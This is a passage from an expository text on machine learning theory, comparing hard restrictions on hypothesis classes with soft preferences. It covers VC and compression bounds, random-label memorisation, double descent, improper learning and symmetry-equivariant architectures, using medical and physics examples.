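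The computer scientist Pedro Domingos raised a related objection to using the bounds as an argument for simplicity. If designers choose a small class of functions in advance and one happens to fit the data, they can expect it to predict well, but the bounds don't show which small class to choose. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2023) accepts this and defends the more modest claim that designers who already know something about the problem can get a stronger guarantee by building that knowledge into a smaller class. The argument for a structural prior therefore depends on the evidence for its assumption, such as the physiology behind a U-shaped temperature curve.

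The theorem also does not imply that people must choose the class by hand. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if a team compares 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples, there is a more than 99% chance that the chosen model's error on new data from the same distribution will be within 3.4 percentage points of its held-out error.

### When a smaller class is harder to search

So far we have assumed that the algorithm always finds the function with the lowest training error. In some small classes this search is extremely hard, and enlarging the class makes it easy. In improper learning, the algorithm may return a function from outside the original class, provided it predicts about as well as the best function inside.

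Suppose a hospital wants an alarm that sounds when a patient matches at least one of three patterns. Each pattern is a list of findings that must be present or absent, such as "low blood pressure and no fever". Logicians call such a rule a three-term DNF (disjunctive normal form). Each of the three patterns can require, forbid or ignore each finding, so d findings allow at most 27^d rules. For 20 findings that is about 4 × 10^28, far too many to try one by one. Assume one of these rules is right about every patient.

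Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010) explain in *The computational complexity of learning* that no algorithm that must return a three-pattern rule can learn this class in polynomial time, unless RP = NP. If RP = NP, randomised algorithms could quickly solve a large family of problems that most computer scientists consider intractable. The proof turns a puzzle into training data. The puzzle is to give each point in a network one of three colours so that no two linked points share a colour.

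Each point in the network corresponds to one finding. For every point, the data include a patient who needs the alarm and has every finding except that one. For every link, the data include a patient who does not need the alarm and has every finding except the two at the link's ends. A three-pattern rule fits all these patients exactly when the puzzle has a solution, with one pattern for each colour. A fast learner could therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

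Improper learning avoids this difficulty by rewriting the rule as an equivalent list of checks, each of which combines one requirement from each of the three patterns. A patient passes a check by meeting any of its requirements, and the alarm sounds if the patient passes every check. A patient who matches none of the patterns fails at least one requirement in each, and so fails the check that combines those requirements.

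The algorithm starts with every possible check of up to three requirements. If any patient who needed the alarm fails a check, the algorithm deletes that check. It never deletes a check in the correct rule, because every patient who needs the alarm passes all of those. The final list fits all the training data, since patients who need the alarm pass every remaining check and all other patients fail at least one check in the correct rule. Zhao proves the same result with a mirror-image version of this algorithm.

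The larger class needs more examples. For 20 findings there are about 10,700 possible checks, so the larger class has up to 2^10,700 lists. To guarantee at most 1% error with 95% confidence, the zero-error bound requires about 6,900 examples for the original class and 740,000 for the larger one. The required sample grows in proportion to d, the number of findings, for the original class and d³ for the larger one. However, with 20 findings, searching the larger class takes at most about eight billion simple comparisons, which an ordinary computer can manage.

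Sometimes learning with a larger class of rules takes few extra training examples. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, mention linear rules in which every weight is 0 or 1, like a checklist that raises an alarm when enough of the chosen items are present. Finding a good checklist is intractable in general unless RP = NP, but finding a good linear rule with arbitrary weights is easy. For both classes, the bounds on the number of examples needed are roughly proportional to the number of items.

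Enlarging the class of rules an algorithm may return does not always make learning easier. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes a proof that, unless RP = NP, rules with two patterns remain hard to learn even if the algorithm may return a rule with any fixed number of patterns. Learning them efficiently requires a different kind of rule. If certain cryptographic assumptions hold, some classes cannot be learned efficiently using any kind of rule that is efficient to evaluate. The paper's example is a class built from many linear boundaries, and an algorithm that learned it quickly could decrypt secret messages. The hard data are encrypted messages, so the result does not show that medical records would be as hard to learn from.

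The search can be hard even when the complexity term is very low. Blanc and colleagues construct a class with a VC dimension of 1 in which each function encodes the solution to a logic puzzle. A slow learner can read the puzzle from a single useful example and solve it by brute force, whereas a fast learner needs enough examples to reveal most of the encoded solution. If P ≠ NP, no fast learner can succeed with nearly as few examples as the slow one.

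Improper learning also gives up the hard restriction. The hospital may have wanted three patterns so that doctors could inspect them, or because every three-pattern rule excludes some dangerous behaviour. A list of several thousand checks may predict equally well but have neither property. If the hospital needs either one, the designers have to search the small class and accept a slow search or a rule that may not be the best one.

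## Ruling hypotheses out or making them less likely

Improper learning enlarges a class to make the search easier. Designers of neural networks enlarge the class much further, often giving a network many more parameters than there are training examples. The success of these networks suggests that hard restrictions may be unnecessary for accuracy when the learner prefers some functions over others. Preferences and hard restrictions are not interchangeable for safety, because a preference leaves the dangerous functions in the class.

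### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested how much a large network can memorise. They took CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training images fall into ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one. They trained standard networks on these labels with the same settings they used for the true ones. Random labels have no connection to the pictures, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. The table gives the results for four networks, trained without regularisers such as a penalty on large weights.

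| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on new images, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.8% | 100.0% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.1% | 99.8% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.4% | 100.0% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.5% | 99.3% |

After training on random labels, all four networks did no better than guessing on new images. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network memorised 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. The networks could even fit the CIFAR-10 labels when the researchers replaced the pictures with random noise.

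These results undermine explanations based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity. If a class can produce every yes-or-no labelling of 50,000 images, its VC dimension is at least 50,000, and Seldin's formula gives a complexity term of at least 9.6. Its Rademacher complexity is also close to the maximum. With the same class, number of examples and algorithm, Inception's generalisation gap was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. A bound that depends only on those three things has to allow for a gap of 90 points, however it measures the class's complexity, so it cannot explain a gap of 14.

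The table also includes two networks with a structural prior. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. This is a hard restriction, and these networks were 24 to 35 points more accurate than the fully connected ones. But they memorised random labels about as well, so the restriction cannot have helped by removing the ability to memorise. The networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of convolution.

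Removing a network's ability to fit random labels may not improve its accuracy on new data much. When Zhang and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights, AlexNet could no longer fit random labels. With true labels, the penalty raised its accuracy on new images only from 76.1% to 77.4%. Inception still fitted random labels perfectly under the same kind of penalty.

### Double descent

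According to the classical account, enlarging a hypothesis class first lowers the error on new data and then raises it. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that the error can then fall again, a pattern they called double descent. They trained a model on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The model computes random features of each image and learns a weight for each. As they added features, the error fell and then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model had just enough freedom to fit the training data exactly. At the peak, its classifications were worthless. With still more features, the error fell below its earlier minimum.

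Past the peak, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and the procedure used gave the one with the smallest weights. Small weights tend to give smooth functions, and a larger class of functions contains smoother ones that fit the data. In an example with ten data points, increasing the number of features from 40 to 4,000 reduced a measure of the size of the weights from 695 to 159, so the larger class led the algorithm to a simpler function. Cutting the large digit model back to 10,000 features would have reduced its capacity and ruined its predictions.

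Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found similar peaks in modern image networks and in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The peaks were clearest when some labels were wrong, but one appeared on CIFAR-100 images without added errors. They argue that the peak occurs when the number of training examples equals the most that the training procedure can fit almost perfectly. More data can therefore push a model into the peak. For some sizes of translation model, training on 18,000 samples gave worse results than training on 4,000.

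Designers rarely have to deal with double descent in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it is no longer expected under common forms of regularisation and generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Wilson adds that physicists had described the effect by 1989 and that it can be reproduced with simple linear models. Double descent shows that a larger hypothesis class does not have to overfit, but it does not imply that a larger class is always better.

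### The limits of uniform convergence

The VC and Rademacher bounds hold for every function in the class at once, a property called uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, proved that such bounds can fail to explain generalization even when they cover only the functions that training can select, and even for a linear model.

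To restate their example with patients, suppose that a few of each patient's readings indicate the outcome and many thousands of others are pure noise. Training gives the model the right weights for the informative readings, but it also adds each training patient's noise to the other weights. For a new patient, the informative readings contribute about 4 points towards the correct answer, and the noise contributes almost nothing because it is unrelated to the stored noise. For a training patient, the noise matches the stored noise, which adds another 32 points.

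If we reverse the sign of every noise reading in the training set, the new records are exactly as likely as the originals, because the noise is symmetric. But each of these patients now gets 4 points for the correct answer and 32 against it, so the model is wrong about all of them. A uniform bound has to hold on nearly all likely datasets, simultaneously for every function that training might select, and it cannot leave out a different bad dataset for each function. The bound is therefore close to 1, even if the class contains only functions that training selects and every one of them is almost perfect on new patients.

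Nagarajan and Kolter observed the same effect in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units. The network was trained to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. As they raised the number of training points from about 4,000 to 65,000, the error on new points fell steadily. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all the moved points.

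They also calculated published bounds for a five-layer network trained on handwritten digits. By the rates they measured, ten times as much data cuts the test error by about 63% but makes the bounds almost five times as large. The bounds behaved better when training processed more examples at each step. The proof does not cover training with explicit regularisation. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a model with few parameters and a good bound, but that bound applies to the modified model and does not explain why the original predicts well.

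### Weighting functions instead of counting them

The finite-class bound gives each function in the class an equal share of the failure probability δ. The shares need not be equal. Suppose that, before seeing any data, the designers give each function h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. They can then allow Hoeffding's inequality to fail for h with probability P(h)·δ. These probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every function with a positive weight satisfies

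R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The countable-hypothesis bound replaces ln|H|, which is the same for the whole class, with ln(1/P(h)), which depends on the function training selects. The class can be infinite, provided its functions can be listed one after another.

A hard restriction is the special case in which P is zero outside the class. If each function in the class has weight 1/|H|, then ln(1/P(h)) equals ln|H| and the formula reduces to the finite-class bound. For a function outside the class, ln(1/P(h)) is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. However, P is used only to compute the bound, and Wilson stresses that it need not be the preference that the training algorithm uses. A network can therefore still compute a function h for which P(h) is zero, unless its architecture cannot represent h.

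Splitting the weight between two classes costs very little. Consider again class A, with 2^20 functions and a best error of 8%, and class B, with 2^1000 functions and a best error of 2%. The designers can give half of the total weight to each class, divided equally among its functions. An algorithm that minimises the bound then gets these guarantees:

| Weights | Guarantee, 10,000 examples | Guarantee, 1,000,000 examples |
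|---|---|---|
| All on class A | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| All on class B | 20.7% | 3.9% |
| Half on each | 11.0% | 3.9% |

The divided weights do almost as well as the better class at both sample sizes, and nobody has to know in advance which class is better. But at a million examples the algorithm selects a function from class B, so if the designers wanted class A because it excluded a hazard, they no longer have that protection.

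PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one function to a probability distribution over functions. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The designers fix a prior distribution P before training, and training produces a posterior distribution Q, from which the system draws a function at random. In the version that Głuch and Urbanke (2023) give in *Bayes Complexity of Learners vs Overfitting*, for losses between 0 and 1, the average risk under Q is at most the average training error plus

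√(D(Q‖P) / (2n)).

Both averages also run over random training sets. The divergence D(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over functions drawn from Q, and it measures how far training moves the distribution from P. If Q puts all its probability on one function, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), as before. If Q is spread over many functions, the divergence can be far smaller. Suppose P is uniform over 2^1000 functions and 2^980 of them fit the data about equally well. If Q is uniform over those 2^980, the divergence is only ln(2^20). With 10,000 examples, the term is then 0.026, compared with 0.186 for a single function.

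The guarantee concerns an average over Q, which is a drawback for safety because a few functions in Q could be far worse than the rest. PAC-Bayes bounds also have some of the same problems as uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter show that such bounds are nearly vacuous in their linear example.

### Bounds from compression

To use the countable-hypothesis bound on a network with millions of parameters, designers must assign a weight P(h) to each function h the network can represent. They commonly give more weight to functions with short descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, and each extra bit halves the weight. Nobody can compute this length in general, but any compressed file that reproduces the function gives an upper limit. If the file has C bits, then ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. The designers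 train the network, measure its training error, compress it and put the file size into the formula.

An uncompressed network is far too large for the bound to be useful. Inception's 1.65 million parameters take about 53 million bits at 32 bits each, which makes the complexity term 19 with 50,000 images. The network would have to shrink to about 180 bytes to bring the term down to 0.1.

Training in a low-dimensional subspace makes such small files possible. The designers fix random starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix A in advance, and restrict the network's weights to θ₀ + Av. Training adjusts only the vector v, which might have 1,000 entries. Anyone with the random seed can regenerate θ₀ and A, so the file needs to contain only v. If four bits are enough for each entry, the file has 4,000 bits and the complexity term is 0.167. The bound is useful only if the network still fits the data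 well with so few adjustable numbers, and image networks often do.

Wilson cites a bound of this family by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues (2022), which guarantees with at least 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters misclassifies no more than 16.6% of CIFAR-10 images. Later work extended compression bounds to language models with billions of parameters. This required two changes to the theory, because the usual loss for predicting words has no maximum and the words in a document are not independent. Some of the newer bounds become tighter as models grow, because larger models can be compressed better after training.

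Compression bounds can distinguish true labels from random ones, unlike bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten categories contain about 166,000 bits of information, and a function that reproduces them all generally can't have a much shorter description. The complexity term for such a function is about 1.07, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be. True labels follow patterns in the images, so a function with a much shorter description can reproduce most of them.

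Limiting training to a random subspace is a hard restriction, and these bounds cover only networks trained or compressed in this way, so they do not show that restriction is useless. However, this restriction is not based on knowledge of the problem and does not rule out any particular hazard.

### The case against hard restrictions

Wilson's argument for replacing hard restrictions with soft preferences rests partly on an experiment with polynomials. He fitted three models to three problems of different complexity. One model could use powers up to 2, another could use powers up to 15, and the third could use powers up to 15 but with a penalty that rose with the power. He averaged the results over 100 fits at each of several sample sizes. The penalised model matched or beat both others on every problem at every sample size.

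The polynomial problems are simple and artificial, but Wilson also points to *residual pathway priors*, a method that Finzi and colleagues published in 2021. It replaces a restriction built into an architecture with a soft preference. On molecules, whose properties do not change when they rotate, a preference for rotational symmetry worked as well as an exact constraint. Where the symmetry was only approximate or absent, the soft version did much better. A cruder method with the same effect starts with a fully connected network and penalises every departure from a convolutional one.

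Neural networks also seem to be biased toward simple functions, even without an added penalty for complexity. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* reports that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigns higher probability to number sequences that short formulas can generate, and that language models with random, untrained weights do too. Goldblum and colleagues also arranged tabular data, such as airline delay records, as images and trained convolutional networks on them. Compression bounds accounted for most of the networks' performance, even though the data had no spatial structure for convolution to use.

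Designers who replace a restriction with a preference no longer risk excluding the right function, but they still have to assume which functions are likely. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) note that in a universal class, which can fit any data, the selected function may still predict badly unless the preference suits the problem.

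### What happens when complex functions are removed

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, directly compared a hard restriction with a soft preference. They used functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions. They measured each function's complexity by how much a standard compression method could shorten its table of outputs. The learners saw the correct output for 100 combinations and had to predict the other 28.

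One learner had no preference and picked at random among the functions that fit. The other two were networks with the same architecture, but their starting weights were drawn from different ranges. The narrow range gave a strong preference for simple functions, and a range eight times as wide gave a weaker one. The researchers then discarded every function above a chosen level of complexity and varied that level.

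When the limit was below the complexity of the correct function, the learners usually could not fit the training data. All three predicted best when the limit equalled that complexity. As the limit rose further, the error of the random learner grew linearly. The finite-class bound for error-free functions predicts this pattern, because the logarithm of the number of functions grows in proportion to the permitted complexity. The error of the network with the strong preference hardly changed, since that network rarely selected the complex functions.

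On accuracy, this supports Wilson. A hard limit made a large difference to a learner without a preference, but little difference to one whose preference suited the target. The preference has to be very strong, though, because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. The network with the weaker preference still overfitted, even though the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. When the correct function was very complex, both networks predicted poorly. The experiment covers small artificial problems, so it does not establish how strong the preference has to be in a large modern model.

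### Architecture or optimiser

If training rarely selects complex functions, the cause could be the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) or the architecture. Zhang and colleagues point out that, for linear models, the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, always arrives at a solution with small weights. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) removed the optimiser's influence by analysing a learner that picks at random from all the weight settings that fit the data.

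If a small network can reproduce the correct function, a large network can contain a copy of it, and many of the remaining weights can then vary without much effect on the output. The correct function therefore takes up a share p of all possible weight settings. A setting whose error on new data exceeds ε fits n training examples with probability at most e^(−εn), so the share of settings that fit the data but have error above ε shrinks quickly as n grows. Once n is well above ln(1/p)/ε, a setting chosen at random from those that fit will almost certainly have error of at most ε.

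The main difficulty is showing that p is large enough. Madhow and Wang prove that for a small network of width w and depth d inside a large one of width W and depth D, the error is at most of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a network of width 10 and depth 3 inside one of width 1,000 and depth 30, the numerator is 900,000, while the large network has about 30 million parameters. The bound depends partly on the size of the simplest adequate explanation, and nobody needs to know that size in advance.

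Related work suggests that not all large classes have this advantage. Głuch and Urbanke found that in linear models every function takes up roughly the same share of the parameter space, so simple functions have no advantage. In a small neural network with one input, functions whose graphs have fewer bends take up a larger share. *The Universality Lens* (Feder, Urbanke and Fogel, 2025) derives a bound for a learner that averages over all models. The bound depends on the share of models close to the truth rather than on the size of the class. The paper's main result assumes that the class contains the truth.

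An architecture can thus supply a useful preference by itself, although nobody could run Madhow and Wang's random learner on a realistic network. Their result also weakens when a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, because their bound is then on the order of that fraction times the network's width. With 1% of labels wrong and a width of 1,000, the bound would be vacuous. The architecture also doesn't fully determine the preference, since Mingard and colleagues changed it substantially by changing only the starting weights.

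### Why average error cannot settle the choice

The evidence for soft preferences mostly concerns average error, but a designer concerned with safety may need to know whether a particular function can ever be selected. Mingard and colleagues drew 10,000 solutions from the network with the strong preference and found none with a complexity above about 70. At 95% confidence, the probability of drawing such a function could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. Removing those functions from the class makes the probability zero, and no sampling is needed to establish this.

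A fixed preference also weakens as data accumulate. Suppose a safe function has a weight of 2^−20 and a dangerous one a weight of 2^−1000. With 10,000 examples, an algorithm that minimises the countable-hypothesis bound selects the dangerous function only if its training error is almost 16 percentage points lower. With a million examples, a difference of 1.6 points is enough. This improves accuracy when the data correct a false assumption, but it weakens safety when the data are misleading.

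A hospital might penalise models in which a worse coma score lowers the estimated risk of death. Suppose its doctors operated at once on patients with a score of 7 but kept those with a milder score of 9 waiting, and more of the second group died. With enough such records, training will overcome the penalty, and the model will learn that the worse score means a lower risk. If doctors then used the model to decide who needed urgent surgery, they could withhold surgery from the patients with a score of 7, whose lives it had been saving. A hard restriction on the direction of the effect prevents this reversal however many records there are.

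An ordinary test might not reveal the difference between the restricted and unrestricted models. If the reversal affects one patient in 10,000, their error rates differ by at most 0.01 percentage points. A test on 10,000 patients has a margin of 1.2 points and would include about one affected patient. Nagarajan and Kolter give a more extreme example using spheres. Their network had low test error but was wrong about every point in a large dataset they had constructed from its training data.

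A hard restriction protects only against behaviour that designers can describe precisely enough to build into the architecture. But designers can use hard restrictions for some inputs and preferences for others. They could fix the direction of the coma score's effect, because they are confident of the physiology and a reversal would be dangerous. For temperature, they could build in only a preference for simple curves, leaving the model free to learn a U-shaped one.

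## Symmetry built into the architecture

Designers can describe symmetries precisely enough to build them into an architecture. A symmetry of a task is a change to the input that leaves the right answer the same or changes it in a known way. Two colliding blocks, for example, behave the same way in a room that faces north as in one that faces east.

### Invariance, equivariance and weight sharing

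Let g be a transformation, such as a shift to the left. A function f is invariant to g if f(g·x) = f(x) for every input x, and equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x). A network that names the animal in a picture should be invariant to shifts, while one that draws the animal's outline should be equivariant, because the outline should move with the animal.

Convolutional networks get their equivariance from weight sharing. A layer that turns one 32 by 32 image into another has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights if each output pixel depends on each input pixel through its own weight. An equivariant layer must use the same weight for every pair of pixels that are the same distance apart in the same direction. If the image wraps around at its edges, there are 1,024 possible combinations of distance and direction, and so 1,024 weights. A 3 by 3 convolution also uses only the nearest input pixels for each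 output pixel, which leaves 9 weights.

The table gives the complexity term from the finite-class bound, treating this layer as the whole model and assuming 32 bits per weight, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

| Layer | Weights | Complexity term |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,048,576 | 34 |
| Equivariant to shifts | 1,024 | 1.07 |
| 3 by 3 convolution | 9 | 0.10 |

The symmetry removes 99.9% of the weights but leaves the bound vacuous. The bound becomes informative only with the second assumption, locality, which is not a symmetry.

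A stack of equivariant layers is equivariant, and summing its outputs over all positions makes the result invariant. Real networks achieve this only approximately, because images have edges and many networks shrink the image between layers by keeping every second position.

### Averaging over a group

Any model can be made invariant without changing its layers. A group is a set of transformations in which any two, one after the other, make another member of the set, and each has an inverse in the set. The four quarter-turns of an image form a group. For a model f and a finite group G, the averaged model is

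f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(g·x), summed over all g in G.

Rotating the image first only reorders the terms in the sum, so the result stays the same. Making the model equivariant instead requires rotating each output back before averaging.

Tissue on a microscope slide has no right way up. Suppose the true chance of cancer for some slide is 0.8, and a model's estimates for its four orientations are 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. Averaging them gives 0.6 for every orientation and reduces the mean squared distance from the truth from 0.09 to 0.04. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, prove that this reduction always equals the variance of the original estimates across equivalent inputs, here 0.05, however the model was trained. The proof requires the symmetry to be true and all orientations to be equally common. If every slide arrived in the orientation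 that gets 0.9, averaging would raise the squared distance from 0.01 to 0.04.

Averaging can also make decisions worse even as it lowers the loss. If the hospital sets an alarm to go off when the model's output is above 0.65, the original model triggers it for two of the four orientations, and the averaged model never does.

### One label for many inputs

The inputs that a group can turn into one another form an orbit. An invariant function has the same value for every input in an orbit, so a label for one member is a label for all of them. For example, the earlier rule that counts abnormal readings is invariant to reordering the ten readings, so the 1,024 possible inputs form only 11 orbits.

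*Improved Generalization Bounds of Group Invariant / Equivariant Deep Networks* (Sannai, Imaizumi and Kawano, 2019) extends this argument to neural networks with continuous inputs. It replaces the input space with a space that has one point per orbit, and measures the size of that space by the number of small balls needed to cover it. For a finite group, the bound on that number shrinks by a factor equal to the size of the group. Ten interchangeable inputs have 3,628,800 orderings, so the main term in the bound on the generalisation gap shrinks by a factor of about 1,900, the square root of the number of orderings.

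However, halving this main term takes 1,024 times as many examples, compared with four times as many for an ordinary bound. A second term does not shrink with the symmetry, and it is about 0.024 for 10,000 examples at 95% confidence.

Elesedy and Zaidi point out that the tighter bound may not mean a real gain, because ordinary training might already favour invariant functions on the data people care about.

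### Proofs of an actual benefit

To show a benefit that is definitely above zero, Elesedy and Zaidi analyse linear regression, where they can calculate the error exactly. They compare the ordinary least-squares model with its averaged version. The inputs are independent and Gaussian, and the true function is linear and respects the symmetry. With d inputs, noise of variance σ² and n > d + 1 examples, averaging lowers the expected loss by

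σ² · k / (n − d − 1),

where k is the number of dimensions that the symmetry removes from the space of linear models.

With 20 inputs, 121 examples and a noise variance of 1, the least-squares model has an expected excess loss of 0.20. If all the inputs are interchangeable, they must share one weight, so k is 19 and averaging removes 0.19 of that loss. If the only symmetry is that the sign of the first input makes no difference, that input's weight must be zero, so k is 1 and averaging removes 0.01. With 1,021 examples, the 0.19 saving falls to 0.019 because the model has already learned most of the symmetry from the data. The saving becomes infinite near n = d, at the same double-descent peak.

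Neural networks are harder to analyse. A wide enough fully connected network can copy any convolutional one by setting some weights to zero and others equal, so a difference in performance has to come from training. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, use the fact that standard training of a fully connected network has no preferred directions in the input space. If someone rotates all the data, training and test points together, the predictions do not change on average. (Such a rotation mixes the pixel values with one another, which is different from turning the picture.)

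In the simplest example, each input has d numbers, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1. The label is the sign of that number. Because training has no preferred directions, a prediction can depend only on the inner products between the new input and the training inputs. With fewer than d/2 examples, at least half of new inputs have their non-zero number in a position that no training example covered. Their inner products with the training inputs are all zero, whichever sign the number has. The network does no better than chance on these inputs, so its overall error is at least 25%.

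In a harder task, the network must learn a weighted sum of the squares of d inputs. With d = 1,000, any learner without preferred directions needs at least 451,349 examples to reduce the squared loss to 10% of the target's average square, while a two-layer convolutional network needs at most 1,000. The learner without preferred directions needs so many because it must in effect be able to learn every rotated version of the task, and the number of independent rotations grows with the square of d.

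The popular optimiser Adam does have preferred directions, so this proof does not cover it. Li and colleagues prove a smaller gap for Adam on a task where the network sees a row of black pixels with two white ones and must tell whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one pixel between them. With 1,000 pixels, a fully connected network needs at least 100 examples to get its error down to 25%, while a convolutional network has a 95% probability of learning the task perfectly from six.

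Li and colleagues chose these tasks to suit convolution, so the numbers do not apply to photographs. Their proofs do suggest why convolutional networks were much more accurate than fully connected ones in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, even though both memorised random labels equally well. The architecture changes which function training selects, even when both networks can fit the data.

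### Partial and false symmetries

Many symmetries hold only in part. A handwritten 6 is still a 6 after a small rotation, but becomes a 9 when turned upside down. In *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, Petrache and Trivedi (2023) derive bounds for a model that must respect only a share λ of a group's transformations. For a finite group and enough data, the part of the bound that limits the generalisation gap falls in proportion to 1/√(nλ) as the share rises, where n is the number of training examples. Because this holds whether or not the data have the symmetry, a false symmetry tightens the bound on the gap as much as a true one, and the damage appears only in the approximation error.

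If the symmetry is exactly true, imposing all of it adds no approximation error. Otherwise, the bound on the total error is lowest somewhere between imposing none of it and imposing all of it. With the constants that Petrache and Trivedi use for illustration, and a group of dimension 1, the minimum is at λ ≈ 0.13 for a million examples and λ ≈ 0.05 for 100 million. As with other approximately true restrictions, it is better to impose less when there is more data. The bound is too general for designers to use to decide how much symmetry to impose on a real task, and Petrache and Trivedi do not expect its minimum to be sharp.

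*Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) describes a small experiment on the effect of building in a false symmetry. Networks were trained to classify points on a disc with a hole in the middle, where the two labels alternate around the circle like petals. With n petals, the pattern looks the same after a turn of 1/n of a circle. One model averaged its output over the n correct rotations. Another averaged over n rotations at 0.7 times the correct angle, which required the same computation but imposed a symmetry the task lacks. A third had no built-in symmetry. All three used the same network of 1,185 parameters.

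Adly recorded how many examples each model needed to reach 80% accuracy. With 12 petals, the model with the correct symmetry needed 400 and the plain network needed 6,400, a ratio of 16. Theory developed for simpler models predicts a ratio of about n. The table shows how fast the saving grows with n. A value of 1 matches the prediction, and a negative value means that the first model falls further behind as n grows.

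| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct symmetry against none | 1.28 | 0.92 to 2.05 |
| The same, allowing for variation between training runs | 1.28 | −0.63 to 1.72 |
| The same, repeated with more finely spaced sample sizes | −0.82 | −4.82 to 1.71 |
| Wrong symmetry against none | −0.77 | −1.93 to 1.48 |
| Correct symmetry against wrong | 1.97 | 0.79 to 3.26 |

Adly claims in the abstract that the wrong symmetry is worse than no constraint. The estimate is in that direction, but its interval includes zero. The experiment supports the weaker claim that the correct symmetry beats the wrong one much more strongly. A penalty on large weights gave no measurable saving either (−0.04, with an interval from −0.66 to 1.09), so the benefit does not seem to come simply from having a constraint. Adly calls the study exploratory, partly because this measure was chosen after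 a first look at the data.

### Augmentation as an alternative

Designers can use data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples, instead of building a symmetry into the architecture. Like residual pathway priors, data augmentation creates a soft preference, in this case for roughly invariant functions.

Adly also tried a form of augmentation, which failed at almost every task with three or more petals, even with 6,400 examples. When Adly also averaged the network's outputs over the rotations at test time, the results exactly matched those of the model with built-in symmetry. Neither result is much evidence about augmentation in general. Ordinary augmentation scores each rotated copy separately, but Adly's training loss used the average output over all the copies, so it never required the right answer for any single copy. With averaging at test time as well, the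 augmented network performs the same computation as the model with built-in symmetry.

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger comparison, between an ordinary transformer and one that is equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. Each network received the shapes and positions of 3 to 10 simulated rigid objects at two moments as they fell and collided, and had to predict their positions at a third. The physics is the same after any of these changes to the scene, provided the direction of gravity turns with it.

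One series of runs fixed the amount of computation and varied the number of distinct training examples. The equivariant model did better throughout, and its advantage grew as the number of examples fell. Data augmentation closed most of the gap. When the ordinary transformer trained on a small dataset thousands of times, with new random transformations on each pass, it used data as efficiently as the equivariant model. Augmentation made no difference when training made only a single pass over a large dataset.

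In the other series, data was practically unlimited, and the researchers varied the computation from 10^16 to 10^19 operations. The equivariant model's loss was about half the ordinary transformer's at every level of computation. According to the fitted curves, the ordinary transformer would need roughly 13 times as much computation to halve its loss. The symmetry still helped when data was plentiful, which suggests that it does more than make up for missing examples.

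It is less clear that the advantage survives in practice. Brehmer and colleagues counted idealised operations, but two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time because the equivariant code ran less efficiently on the hardware. The ratio between the fitted curves also falls from 2.3 at the smallest compute budget to 1.8 at the largest, though the uncertainty is too great to tell whether this trend is real. The study covers one task, and its largest compute budget is about a millionth of what the largest language models of the time used.

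The ordinary transformer in this comparison also had structural priors. Neither model's predictions depended on the order in which the parts of each object were listed. Both models could only move each object as a rigid whole, so no amount of training could produce a model that bent a block. In early tests, this rigidity improved predictions substantially.

### Which symmetries a transformer learns

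Augmentation's success on rigid bodies might not extend to other symmetries. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small plain transformer to classify three-dimensional objects, each given as a set of points, and varied the number of transformed copies per object. The model learned shifts, rotations and changes of scale most easily when each came alone. Combinations of these were harder, and transformations that distort angles, such as shearing, were hardest. They remained hardest even with many more copies, including on a dataset where distortion never changes the right label (a stretched ring, for example, still has one hole).

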